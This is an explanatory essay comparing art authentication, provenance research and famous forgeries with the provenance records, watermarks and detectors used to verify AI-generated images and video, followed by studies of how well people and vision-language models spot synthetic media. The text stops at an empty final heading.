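# Art authentication and provenance records as a precedent for verifying AI-generated images and video

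## What is being authenticated, in a painting and in an image file?

Art authentication is the practice of establishing who made an artwork. Museums, dealers, auction houses and scholars do it because a picture's price and its place in art history depend on its attribution. Publishers, camera makers and software companies now face a problem that seems similar. Generative AI models produce images and video that many viewers cannot tell from camera recordings, so these companies need ways to establish where a given file came from. Images, video or audio that a generative model has made or substantially altered are usually called synthetic media. People working on the problem have borrowed from the art trade, most visibly the word "provenance". Whether they can also borrow its methods depends on what each field is trying to establish.

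### Methods for paintings, tools for files

The art trade relies on three kinds of evidence. In connoisseurship, an expert compares a work with others already accepted as the artist's and judges whether the same person made it. Provenance is the documented history of a work's owners and locations from the artist to the present, which researchers piece together from receipts, letters, and the stamps and labels on the back of a picture. Technical analysis is laboratory study of materials and structure, using X-rays, infrared imaging or small samples of paint. *Bridging the Gap Between the Traditional and the Digital* (Riezebos, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, lists four methods because it splits connoisseurship into analysis of how a picture looks and research into how the artist worked.

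The result is an attribution, a judgement about who made the work. Attributions are often graded, with labels such as "by" an artist, "studio of" or "circle of". An attribution can be wrong without anyone having lied, whereas a forgery is a work that someone made or altered to deceive others about its origin. In 1938 *The Supper at Emmaus* sold for 520,000 Dutch guilders as a seventeenth-century painting by Johannes Vermeer, but Han van Meegeren had painted it about a year earlier.

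Files have their own tools. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describe the main ones:

- A signed content record is information about a file's origin and edits, sealed with a digital signature that breaks if anyone tampers with it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. Its signed bundle of statements is a manifest, and users see it under the name Content Credentials.
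- A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound, which software can read later even if the file has changed somewhat.
- An ordinary hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A soft hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so a service can match copies against a database.
- A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether a file is synthetic. The result is a probability. Truepic, a company that sells tools for signed records, gives the example of an 80% likelihood that AI generated something.

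The content record roughly corresponds to the art trade's ownership history, and the detector to the connoisseur's eye. The watermark also has a rough counterpart. The Van Gogh Museum sells 3D replicas of some of its paintings, and *Artificial Authenticity* (Adler, 2023), a law review article, reports that each one carries an unbreakable seal so that nobody can sell it as an original. The museum can do this because it controls the making of the replicas. An AI company can similarly mark its own model's output, but it has no such control over anyone else's.

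### Four questions in one word

The philosopher Floridi (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes and a Future of Ectypes*, tests authenticity with the question "Is this artefact what it claims to be?" His example is John Myatt, a forger whose pictures became so famous that people now value them at up to $40,000 each as "genuine fakes". The same canvas passes the test if the seller calls it a Myatt and fails if the seller attributes it to the painter it imitates.

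For pictures in general, "authentic" runs together at least four claims, and each answers a different question:

- Origin: who or what made this?
- Custody: where has it been since?
- Alteration: has anyone changed it?
- Truth: is what it shows true?

A painting or an image file can be authentic in one respect and not in another. A picture originally painted entirely by Rembrandt may carry later repairs, since restorers change a painting's material to preserve it. An unaltered photograph of a flood misleads people when someone posts it under the name of the wrong city. Truepic describes a simpler trick, in which someone sets a phone's clock wrong before taking a picture, so that the file's original data includes a false date. The company uses this example to argue against detectors, which cannot catch the false date. A signature would not catch it either, unless the signing system could check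 the time independently.

Art authentication is mostly about origin. Custody matters largely as evidence for origin, because an unbroken chain of owners shows that the canvas now in the museum is the one that left the studio. A large exception is research into looting, especially between 1933 and 1945, where custody matters in its own right because museums are tracing owners to find out whether a work was stolen. Authentication rarely concerns whether what a picture shows is true. The tests of *The Supper at Emmaus*, for example, did not address whether the supper took place.

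Adler recounts a case that shows how completely an artwork's value depends on its origin. In 2011 the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to show a 2006 neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that spells out the word "America". The sculpture belonged to the Tate Modern in London and ran on British voltage, so Ligon suggested that the Brooklyn firm that had fabricated it make another. The Whitney displayed the copy under the original's title and date, discreetly included the words "exhibition copy" in the wall text, and presumably destroyed the copy when the show closed. A real Ligon has sold for $3,973,000, but Adler observes that a perfect duplicate from the same workshop would be worth only as much as an ordinary neon sign. Adler's "norm of authenticity" is the rule that ties a work's value to the identity of the artist, even when the artist never touched the object.

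A viewer of a news video, by contrast, wants to know whether the explosion happened or whether the minister said those words, and cares who held the camera only so far as it helps to settle that. The tools for files do not answer this question directly. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance is "not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts whoever signed it. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, C2PA covers how someone created a file, and a companion framework, CAWG, adds the "who" and the "why". Even with both, the viewer learns about the file's origin and alteration but must still infer whether what it shows is true.

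Many people care about who made an image file, just as art buyers care about who made a painting. They include illustrators who want credit for their drawings and collectors of digital art. The art precedent fits these illustrators and collectors better than it fits the news audience.

### Where an exact copy counts as the real thing

The central issue in the Ligon case is a puzzle that philosophers of art have worked on since the 1960s. D'Cruz and Magnus (2014) illustrate it with two examples in *Are digital images allographic?*. In the first, a student paints a duplicate of Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks*. The duplicate is not a Hopper, however close the match, and offering it as one is illicit. In the second, the same student copies out Ezra Pound's poem "In a Station of the Metro". The result is still Pound's poem, even in the student's handwriting, and nothing about it is fake.

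The American philosopher Nelson Goodman named two kinds of art, autographic and allographic, in *Languages of Art* (1968). An art is autographic, he wrote in the second edition, if a copy does not become genuine just by matching the original perfectly (Goodman, 1976). Painting is autographic, while poetry and music are allographic, so any correct copy of a poem is the poem. An autographic work need not be one of a kind. There are many genuine casts of Rodin's *The Thinker* and many genuine prints of Dürer's *Four Horsemen*, but each print must come from Dürer's original block, and an identical sheet made some other way is a forgery. Goodman later said that the distinction depends only on whether a work's identity is independent of its history of production.

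A poem is written in a notation, as a string of words and punctuation marks, so anyone can check a copy by its spelling without knowing its history. A painting has no such notation, and nobody can say on principle which features of its surface are incidental.

By this test, a digital image seems to be like the poem. It is a grid of pixels, each with its colour stored as a binary number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Digital Art* explains that all instances of a binary number are interchangeable, so the copy on a reader's phone is as much the image as the file on the photographer's memory card. Philosophers disagree about why. Zeimbekis agrees that digital pictures are allographic but denies that they have a notation, and he thinks all pictures, including paintings, could in principle be treated as replicable. D'Cruz and Magnus reply that digital images do have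 a notation, and that this distinguishes them from paintings.

D'Cruz and Magnus are less sure about photographs. Suppose someone in Canada doodles some grey splodges in a drawing program. A computer in China, generating files at random, happens to produce the same image pixel for pixel, and so does a tourist in San Francisco who photographs the fog. The upper-left pixel in all three is grey, with a value of 65. The person doodling chose that colour, and details of the program determined it in the random file. In the photograph, it depended on the thickness of the fog, and thinner fog would have made a brighter pixel. The picture seems to be essentially a photograph of that fog, which would make photography autographic even when it is digital. But one can also treat a photograph purely as a pattern of shape and colour, and then it is allographic. D'Cruz and Magnus leave the matter open and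 admit that they are "not entirely of one mind".

The three files in the fog example have identical pixels, so no inspection of the pixels, by eye or by software, can tell them apart. They differ only in their histories, and evidence of those histories has to come from outside the pixels. In practice, generated images are seldom this hard to distinguish, and a model may leave statistical traces that a detector can find. But the example shows a limit on inspecting content that even a better detector cannot remove.

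A photograph or video also loses less by being copied than a painting does, since a faithful copy of a Vermeer is only a copy. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, traces a portrait of the young Abraham Lincoln from the daguerreotype to a photograph of it, then to a halftone in a magazine and a digital scan. What appears at each step depends on Lincoln's face, so the scan is still linked to him. By the same reasoning, a faithful copy of a news video is as good a record of the event as the original file. Software uses a stricter test of sameness than Goodman's, however, because the same pixels saved in another format make a different file with a different hash. This is one reason soft hashes are useful.

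Generated images complicate the scheme a little further. D'Isa and Manera's *From the represenationalist stance to conceptual blending in AI-generated images* calls them a mixed case, in which the text prompt works like a musical score and the resulting image is autographic, a particular execution of it. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the same prompt can yield quite different pictures. Once the image exists, however, anyone can copy it perfectly, and in that respect it is no more autographic than any other file.

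### The direction of the lie

An art forger attributes a work to someone who didn't make it. Van Meegeren's picture was worth a fortune only as a Vermeer, so everything about it had to point to Vermeer. A deceptive synthetic image usually has no named author, but is passed off as a camera's record of something real.

That claim is powerful because people trust photographs in a way they don't trust paintings. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, viewers rarely expect a painting to depict reality faithfully but still expect a photograph to. Magnus explains the difference using the work of the philosopher Kendall Walton. A painter can include only what they noticed or believed, but a camera records what was in front of it, whatever the photographer thought, so a viewer can learn things from a photograph that the photographer never knew. Another philosopher, Regina Rini,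 has suggested that once any photograph might be a fabrication, viewers must again rely on someone's honesty, as they do with a painting. Magnus only partly agrees, because if an image is a photograph, what it shows doesn't depend on anyone's word. But a viewer may still have to take someone's word that it is a photograph, or else investigate the chain of evidence.

A generated picture of Lincoln has some of the same mechanical character, because his features come from training photographs and not from the user's beliefs about him. Magnus finds the difference in the errors each process can make. A photograph can make a house look like a barn, but never because of how a word is spelled. When the prompt spelled Lincoln's name "Ehbruham Lynkon", the model produced a man who did not look much like him.

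An art forger has to match one artist's habits, and experts can compare the result with that artist's limited body of accepted work, often listed in a scholarly catalogue called a catalogue raisonné. Someone faking a news photograph only has to match photographs in general, so checkers have no artist's known work to compare it with. But the picture is presented as showing a particular place and moment, so they may be able to consult footage from other cameras and witnesses, which art experts can seldom do.

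Real image and video files can also be passed off as fake. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic, or synthetic content appear authentic. Even without an attacker, genuine photographs have been labelled as fakes because of detector errors, according to Communications of the ACM. The motive for passing off real work as fake is more common with files than with paintings, since many people would like to see a real video of themselves dismissed, while few would profit from passing off a real Vermeer as a fake.

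Some deceptive files carry a false claim about who made them, as a forged painting does. One attack that Young and colleagues list is misattribution, in which someone alters a manifest or watermark so that a file appears to come from an organisation that never made it. Another case is a picture in a living illustrator's style, sold as that illustrator's work. The art trade's experience applies most directly to files like these.

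### Who draws the comparison, and why

Truepic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison with art, writes that provenance "has long been used in the art world". It argues for sealing a record of a file's origin into the file at creation, with detection as an interim aid for files that lack such a record. The argument depends on a shift in meaning. Truepic describes art provenance as documenting how, when and where something was made, but in the art trade the word mainly means the work's later history of ownership. Privacy Guides (2025), a non-commercial site, also introduces content records by way of art and antiques, but defines provenance as a history of ownership.

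Riezebos takes the analogy more literally and applies the art trade's methods to digital paintings and AI-generated images. The thesis concludes that these methods still work if they focus on information instead of physical characteristics. It defines authenticity as the extent to which verifiable information is available about a work's origin, authorship and production history. This definition is sensible for art, but for news it leaves out whether the content is true, and it makes authenticity depend on how much documentation survives.

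*Toward a Unified Art ID* (Chun, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares six standards for identifying works and recording their history. Among them are C2PA and the Art Identification Standard, which assigns each artwork an identifier on a blockchain (a shared ledger designed to resist later changes). The paper aims to combine the best of these standards and ends by proposing its own identifier scheme, so the comparison is also an argument for that scheme. The art standard has fields for an object's measurements and current location. The fields listed for C2PA include the place of creation and the type of digital source but not a current location, which makes sense because copies of a file can be in many places at once. The art standard also has tiers for how confident one can be that an identifier belongs to a particular object, evidently because its designers expected that some paintings would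 be separated from their paperwork.

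## How do experts recognise an artist's hand, and how often are they wrong?

When a painting has lost its paperwork, its attribution rests largely on how it looks. A connoisseur first studies works that scholars already accept as the artist's, preferably including some that the artist signed and dated, to learn habits such as how the artist modelled a face or loaded a brush. The connoisseur then looks for the same habits in the doubtful picture, and for anything the artist is not known to have done. Other specialists may disagree with the result.

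Experts often disagree about who painted a picture, even a very famous one. In November 2017 Christie's sold *Salvator Mundi* as a Leonardo da Vinci for $450.3 million. *Leonardo, Morelli, and the Computational Mirror* (Langmead, Nygren and colleagues, 2021) describes how three leading scholars see it. Martin Kemp of Oxford supports the attribution. Carmen Bambach of the Metropolitan Museum attributes the picture to Leonardo's assistant Boltraffio. Luke Syson, who once included it in an exhibition at the National Gallery in London, thinks Leonardo painted parts of it and assistants did much of the rest. Nobody can now observe how the picture was painted, so there is no way to check which of them is right. For the same reason, nobody can give an error rate for connoisseurship as a whole. One can only look at cases where a forger confessed or the experts changed their minds.

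### Morelli's ears and thumbs

Giovanni Morelli (1816–1891) tried to make the comparison more systematic. Before he began publishing his method in 1874, connoisseurs mostly judged a picture as a whole, by what he dismissively called the "general impression". Morelli thought they should look at the parts painters pay least attention to, such as earlobes, fingernails and toes. He believed painters do these by habit, in much the same way throughout their careers. Viewers hardly notice such details either, so an imitator is likely to get them wrong.

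One of Morelli's examples begins with a portrait of Bishop Ludovico Beccadelli, which Titian signed and dated in 1552. Because the attribution is secure, Morelli can use the portrait to learn what is typical of Titian. He notes that the ball of the thumb is too strongly developed and that the ear is round. He then finds the same ear in all of Titian's early works and most of those from his middle period, and the same thumb in many other paintings and drawings. Finding both in an unattributed painting is evidence that Titian painted it. Morelli's books show ears and hands as simple outlines, arranged in grids so that readers can compare them.

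Salt points out in *Snow White meets Giovanni Morelli* that Morelli's method needs a fairly large number of known works to establish how an artist habitually draws an ear. This makes the method hard to apply to Leonardo, since only 10 to 20 surviving paintings have a reasonable claim to be his. A forger who has read Morelli can also copy the ears, and the method assumes that the known works really are by the artist.

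### A fake among the accepted works

That assumption failed badly with Vincent van Gogh's work in the 1920s. Otto Wacker, a Berlin dealer, put 33 supposed Van Goghs on the market, claiming they came from a Russian aristocrat who had smuggled them into Switzerland and could not be named. Several experts nonetheless signed paper certificates of authenticity. One of these experts, the Dutch scholar Jacob-Baart de la Faille, also listed all 33 in his 1928 catalogue raisonné of Van Gogh.

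Feilchenfeldt describes in *Van Gogh fakes* how the fraud came to light. In January 1928 the Cassirer gallery in Berlin was about to open a Van Gogh exhibition and had left spaces on the walls for four pictures from Wacker. When they arrived, Grete Ring, a partner in the firm, stopped short at the sight of them. She called over her fellow partner, Feilchenfeldt's father, and they agreed that all four were fakes. They had detected by eye a fraud that other experts, also judging by eye, had missed. It probably helped that they saw the four pictures in a room full of real Van Goghs.

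The experts who testified at Wacker's trial in 1932 could not agree:

- De la Faille had accepted all 33 pictures in 1928 and listed them all as fakes in a book of 1930. He now thought that five were genuine after all.
- The critic Julius Meier-Graefe, who had also signed paper certificates, now believed that every one was a fake. He added that collectors who relied on experts' opinions had themselves to blame.
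- H. P. Bremmer, adviser to the great Dutch collector Helene Kröller-Müller, judged eight genuine and eight forged, on the basis of "inner perception".
- Hans Rosenhagen, a reviewer who had written favourable reports on 14 of them, called the pictures inferior but genuine.
- Ludwig Justi, director of Berlin's Nationalgalerie, had hung ten of them next to Kröller-Müller's collection for comparison. He was sure that all were forgeries.

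Feilchenfeldt considers the most important testimony to be about sales records rather than style. Van Gogh's nephew told the court that the family's records of the pictures it sold showed no large sale to a Russian. The court convicted Wacker of fraud, but de la Faille still readmitted several of the pictures in his 1939 edition. One was a self-portrait that the Tate later considered acquiring (The Art Newspaper, *Tate considered acquiring a Van Gogh self portrait later exposed as fake*, 2024).

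Once a fake is in the catalogue, experts judge other pictures against it, so more work by the same forger will seem to match the artist. For the trial, the restorer Kurt Wehlte X-rayed a Wacker picture and a Van Gogh believed to be genuine, *Wheatfield with Reaper*, and the images clearly showed two different techniques. But the 1970 edition of the catalogue classed *Wheatfield with Reaper* as a forgery too. If that is right, Wehlte had only shown that two forgers worked differently. The painting went missing during the Second World War, so nobody can examine it again.

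Experts can avoid circular reasoning by comparing doubtful pictures only with works whose ownership history leads straight back to the artist's family. This works fairly well for Van Gogh, because most of his pictures passed to his brother Theo. But Feilchenfeldt notes that people have wrongly attributed works to Van Gogh simply because they turned up in Theo's estate. An unbroken chain of owners would not reveal these honest misattributions.

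### Why a forgery can look wrong decades later

Kröller-Müller bought one of Wacker's pictures, a seascape, in December 1928, almost a year after Ring had stopped in front of the four canvases. Her museum took it off display only in 1947 and put it back on show, as a fake, in spring 2026. *A Dutch museum has just put its fake Van Gogh on show* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the museum now thinks Wacker's younger brother Leonhard painted it. The museum's curator, Renske Cohen Tervaert, says neither the colours nor the short brushstrokes match what Van Gogh painted on his trip to the Mediterranean in June 1888. The style is slightly closer to his work from a year later.

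Ring later offered an explanation, which Feilchenfeldt quotes at length, for why Bremmer recommended the picture despite the mismatch. German buyers knew Van Gogh from his letters and revered him as a tragic genius, but there were too few of his pictures to meet demand. Wacker offered popular subjects at affordable prices. Ring also thought that experts' knowledge could mislead them, since a forgery can evoke associations formed through long familiarity with genuine works.

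Abraham Bredius, the leading authority on Vermeer, declared Han van Meegeren's forgery *The Supper at Emmaus* genuine before its sale in 1938. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of van Meegeren's fake Vermeers partly to a lack of rigorous technical analysis and partly to a wish to "complete" Vermeer's small body of work. Hardly any of Vermeer's surviving pictures are religious, so some scholars hoped to find a large biblical scene like this one. Dutch museums bought van Meegeren's forgeries. In 1945, accused of selling Dutch cultural property to the Nazis, he confessed that he had painted the pictures himself, and he became a national hero. Laboratory evidence, including later dating of his lead white pigment, supported the confession.

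Viewers today often wonder how anyone could have taken these pictures for Vermeers, and some say the faces look like 1930s film stars. A forger can't help painting partly in the taste of their own time. Experts of the same period share that taste, so they don't notice it, but it becomes visible once fashions change. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that each van Meegeren scholars accepted also widened their idea of what a Vermeer could look like, which made the next one easier to accept. After the confession, people could group the van Meegerens together, and their shared features stood out. Hindsight surely plays a part too, since everyone who now finds the fakes obvious already knows they are fakes.

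The pattern is much older than van Meegeren. Around 1755 the painter Anton Raphael Mengs made a fake Roman fresco of Jupiter kissing Ganymede, a forgery he later confessed to. Johann Joachim Winckelmann, the foremost historian of ancient art, praised it as a rare survival. Fu and colleagues attribute the mistake to Winckelmann's idealised view of antiquity, which the fresco matched.

### Counting Rembrandts

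Most paintings wrongly attributed to Rembrandt are not forgeries. Rembrandt ran a busy studio and encouraged his pupils to paint like him. He signed some pictures in full, abbreviated his name on others and left many unsigned, so signatures are of limited use. In the 1930s scholars accepted more than 600 paintings as his, and Abraham Bredius published one of the standard lists in 1935.

The Rembrandt Research Project began a systematic review of these attributions in 1968. According to Fu and colleagues, it combined connoisseurship with archival research, X-rays and the dating of wooden panels by their tree rings. The project downgraded many accepted paintings and restored others that earlier scholars had excluded. When it ended in 2014, the total number of accepted paintings was between 300 and 350.

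If today's list is right, nearly half of the attributions of the 1930s were wrong. That is probably the closest thing connoisseurship has to an error rate, but it is rough, because Rembrandt's pupils make him an unusually hard case and the new list also depends on judgement. Some paintings have gone from Rembrandt to "studio of" and back again, and at least one of those changes must have been a mistake. Still, the review shows that experts can correct attributions on a large scale when someone pays for decades of work on a single artist.

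### Attribution by machine

Software that attributes paintings still depends on experts' tastes and reputations, because it learns from pictures that people have already labelled. A program trained on de la Faille's 1928 catalogue would have learned to attribute Wacker's brushwork to Van Gogh.

Morelli's method looks almost like an algorithm, and Langmead and colleagues tried running it as one. They used Google's software to find faces in 1,866 digital images from the Kress Collection of old master paintings, and it found 3,205, which they estimated to be about 71% of the faces in the pictures. They cut out the eyes and mouths, described each one by the direction and strength of its edges, and had a program group them by similarity. The groups did not correspond to artists, or to anything else that the art historians could recognise. The program lacked a human connoisseur's judgment about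 which differences between two mouths matter. The result doesn't refute Morelli, whose best-known examples are ears and hands, and the team never meant to test whether he was right.

#### Two answers about Raphael

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child that a Cheshire businessman bought in 1981. In early 2023, researchers from the universities of Nottingham and Bradford used face recognition to compare it with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence study determined a painting with mysterious origins* reports 97% similarity between the two Madonnas and 86% between the two children. The researchers counted anything above 75% as identical.

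Artnet News' *Researchers Used Facial Recognition Technology to Identify a Long-Lost Painting by Raphael* reported the 97% similarity score as a "97 percent chance" that Raphael had painted the Tondo. But the score measures how alike two faces are, and a good copy of Raphael's Madonna by anyone should also score highly. To turn the score into a probability of authorship, one would need to know how often copies reach 97%.

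Art Recognition, a company that offers authentication by AI, then did its own analysis and reported an 85% probability that the painting was not by Raphael. Art Recognition's *Raphael* explains that the company's model considers brushstrokes, colours and the placement of objects. It learns from authentic works and from "negative examples", which are pictures by other people. The Bradford group later built a second system along similar lines, but trained it on 49 images with no imitations of Madonna paintings among the negative examples, while Art Recognition used more than 100 images, including fake Madonnas. If all the Madonnas a program has seen are by Raphael, it may learn to recognise Madonnas in general rather than Raphael's work.

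The company has an obvious interest in this comparison, although it has released its training images so others can check them. It may be right about the Tondo, since many art historians also reject the attribution to Raphael, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests*. But their agreement does not independently confirm the company's result, because art historians helped choose and label the training images.

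#### Asking a chatbot

Most people will never use a specialised system like these, but they may well show a picture to a general-purpose chatbot. Fu and colleagues tested six vision language models, which can answer questions about images, on 39,530 paintings by 128 artists from the WikiArt collection. They asked twice whether each picture was a real painting by a named artist, once naming the actual artist and once naming a different artist chosen at random. The models could answer only yes or no, so a model that always answered yes would be right exactly half the time.

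Two of the six models came close to failing in this way. Pixtral-12B tended to agree with whichever name it was given, while GPT-4.1-mini tended to say no to both. The best two, Gemma3-12B and LLaMa3.2-11B, got more than 70% right on each question. Results varied widely by artist, from over 90% right on average for the Japanese printmaker Utagawa Kuniyoshi to about chance for M. C. Escher. Van Gogh was among the ten artists with the worst results. None of the models accepted the *Mona Lisa* as a Leonardo.

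The wording of the question may partly explain the odd *Mona Lisa* result. "Is this a real painting from" a given artist combines authorship and authenticity in one question, and a cautious model might decline to call any digital image a real painting. In another respect the test was easy, because it is much harder to tell a Rembrandt from the work of his best pupil than a Titian from a randomly chosen Warhol. The answer key was WikiArt's labels, which come from the same tradition of expert attribution. The models were also small, and far more capable ones are available in late 2026, so the scores don't show what a current chatbot can do.

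The second half of the experiment used imitations. GPT-4.1-mini described each painting, and three image generators used the descriptions to make new pictures in the same artist's style, so the right answer was always no. Three of the models rejected nearly all the pictures from two of the generators, Flux and F-Lite. Pictures from the third, Stable Diffusion, were harder to identify as imitations. GPT-4.1-mini still rejected more than 95% of them, but this is less impressive because it also rejected real paintings. The other models were noticeably more likely to accept an imitation when the question named the artist it imitated.

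Stable Diffusion also added the swirls of *The Starry Night* to the skies in its Van Gogh imitations, even when the original painting had none, and it added clocks to pictures in the style of Dalí. Its imitations followed the popular idea of the artist, much as Wacker's did.

#### Measuring brushwork

In June 2026 researchers at the Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France published a different approach, which uses the fractal dimension to measure how rough a painting's surface appears. To calculate this dimension, one covers the surface with boxes of side ε and counts the boxes needed, N. On a fractal surface, N grows in proportion to ε^(−D) as the boxes get smaller, where D is the fractal dimension. D is 2 for a perfectly flat surface and approaches 3 for an extremely rough one.

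From 1999, researchers proposed fractal criteria for recognising Jackson Pollock's drip paintings. *Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis* (2007) reports a test of the criteria on seven paintings, including three by Pollock and two commissioned from local artists, and concludes that they are useless for authentication. A follow-up, *Reply to Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"* (2008), reports that both commissioned paintings passed as Pollocks. Later researchers refined the method, and *Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings* (2026) credits them with answering the criticisms.

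*Fractal maths helps distinguish genuine artworks from forgeries* (Banks, 2026) describes how a French team compared paintings with eight accepted Van Goghs. The team measured each of the eight as a whole, along with one representative patch of its brushwork, which gave a baseline of 16 values. *Sunset at Montmajour*, which the Van Gogh Museum authenticated in 2013, fitted the baseline. *The Plowmen*, a reputed fake, was far outside it. Eight works by the seventeenth-century painter David Klöcker Ehrenstrahl were also clearly distinct from the Van Goghs.

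The publisher's announcement, *New scientific method can now tell real Van Goghs from fakes* (Holst, 2026), says the method reliably distinguishes authentic paintings from "known forgeries", but the team tested only one forgery. Ehrenstrahl is an easy contrast because his surfaces are much smoother than Van Gogh's. A group of good imitations, such as the surviving Wacker forgeries, would be a harder and more useful test.

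The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Surface Topography and Multi-scale Complexity* (Berkmans, 2025), gives more reasons for caution. It covers the same two test paintings with a different calculation, which put the authentic works at around 2.85 and *The Plowmen* at about 2.3. Software converted photographs of the paintings to greyscale and treated brightness as height, so a pale stroke counted as a ridge even if the paint was flat. Lighting and camera settings could therefore affect the result. *The Plowmen* is also small and painted on a wood panel, while the eight reference works are on canvas, and the difference in support might account for some of the gap. Berkmans acknowledges that so few paintings cannot support robust conclusions. He tried to compensate by resampling the data 100,000 times, but resampling cannot show how a painting outside the sample would score.

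*Fractal and statistical characterization of brushstroke on paintings* (Bigerelle et al., 2023), an earlier study from the same group, measured actual relief with a microscope, taking a reading every thousandth of a millimetre. That avoids the problem with brightness, but someone has to bring the microscope to the painting. The team would still need experts to say which paintings belong in the baseline. The label on the one fake, *The Plowmen*, also came from people. The Van Gogh Museum disputed the painting, some private evaluations suggested that it might be genuine, and its sale stopped over unresolved questions about its provenance.

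## Can people tell AI-generated images by looking?

A connoisseur tries to work out which painter made a picture, while someone looking at an image online usually has the simpler question of whether a generative model made it. Since about 2023, many researchers have tested how well people answer this question, mostly by showing them images one at a time and asking "real or AI?" The researchers know where every image came from, so they can calculate an error rate, which nobody can do for connoisseurship as a whole.

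### Still images

Microsoft ran one of the largest tests as an online game called "Real or Not". Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a week of play in August 2024, when about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgements. Players were right 62% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by answering "AI" every time, since about two thirds of the images came from AI. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. The generators included DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, which are now old, and the researchers think people would probably do worse with newer ones.

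People did better in another large online test. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. Kellogg Insight, a Northwestern University magazine, reports more than 50,000 participants. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so the average in a study like this depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult Midjourney images for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and the 165 participants averaged only 54%.

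The main evidence that people can still do well comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), in which South Korean researchers showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each. Half were real photographs, and the rest were versions of such photographs made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants averaged 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell with age, from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. The task was fairly easy in some ways, since every image was a single face and participants first practised on four portraits with feedback. People who said they had looked at texture did slightly better, so the texture of the AI portraits was presumably still recognisable.

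Some AI models now do better than people on these portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 of them. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, OpenAI's newly released gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified every AI portrait but also labeled 23% of the real photographs as AI, whereas people made both kinds of mistake about equally often. Over six runs with different practice examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the images.

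Reviews of the research are less encouraging than Kim and Kim's result. Alexander Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers found that people detect deepfakes at close to chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of text and other media, and 17 of them gave reason to doubt that people do better than chance. But an average over so many different tests is hard to interpret, because a few easy or difficult images can change the result of a single test.

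### Video

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people without professional experience in AI or video production to judge 36 silent clips, half of them real. The participants were right 60% of the time. They recognised only 43% of the clips generated from a text description alone as AI, and only 48% of the real nature footage as real.

The most recent test of video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), uses clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer, because fake statements by public figures are an obvious way to spread disinformation. The generated clips came from seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. An estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, watched the clips without sound, five seconds at a time. They identified 53% of the generated clips as fake, compared with 75% and 70% of the fakes in two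 other recent collections, which rely more on swapping or animating faces. They recognised 76% of the real clips as real.

The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result. The students called 53% of the generated clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, whereas someone guessing blindly would call both fake equally often. The subtitle is accurate, however, for the open-source generator LTX 2.3. When it animated a still frame from a real video, the students called the result fake 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called real clips fake.

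### Do artists see more?

If connoisseurship transfers to AI images, experienced artists should be better at spotting them. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human artworks and AI images in seven styles, from watercolour to anime. The study compared three groups of people with commercial detectors, the best of which was Hive.

| Who judged | Correct overall | Human art called AI | AI images called human |
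|---|---|---|---|
| 177 members of the public | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| 13 expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive (software) | 98% | 0% | 3% |

The figures leave out "not sure" answers, so they may slightly overstate everyone's accuracy. Even so, artistic training clearly helped. It helped least with oil and acrylic paintings, where professional artists were right 66% of the time, compared with 82% for cartoons.

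The experts looked for things that no human would do with the materials. In one supposed watercolour, white lines lay over dark ones, which is impossible because watercolour is transparent. In a supposed sketch, some lines looked like pencil and others like charcoal, though artists rarely mix the two. Morelli's method relies on the small habits of one painter, whereas these experts compared each picture with what human artists in general can and would do.

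This method has a weakness, because human artists make mistakes too. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch did not quite line up with the latch. The experts took this as a sign of AI, but it was a human painter's careless mistake. Several of the experts were frustrated to learn that they had called other artists' work AI-generated.

The study used image generators from 2023 and early 2024. More recent work suggests that expertise still helps, though perhaps less. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), self-described art experts identified 67% of pictures correctly, compared with 59% for people with no familiarity with art. *Judging AI-generated paintings* also reports a significant difference between people with different levels of art education. Neither result is directly comparable with the 2024 study, because the pictures and the definitions of an expert differ.

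### Why there is no hand to learn

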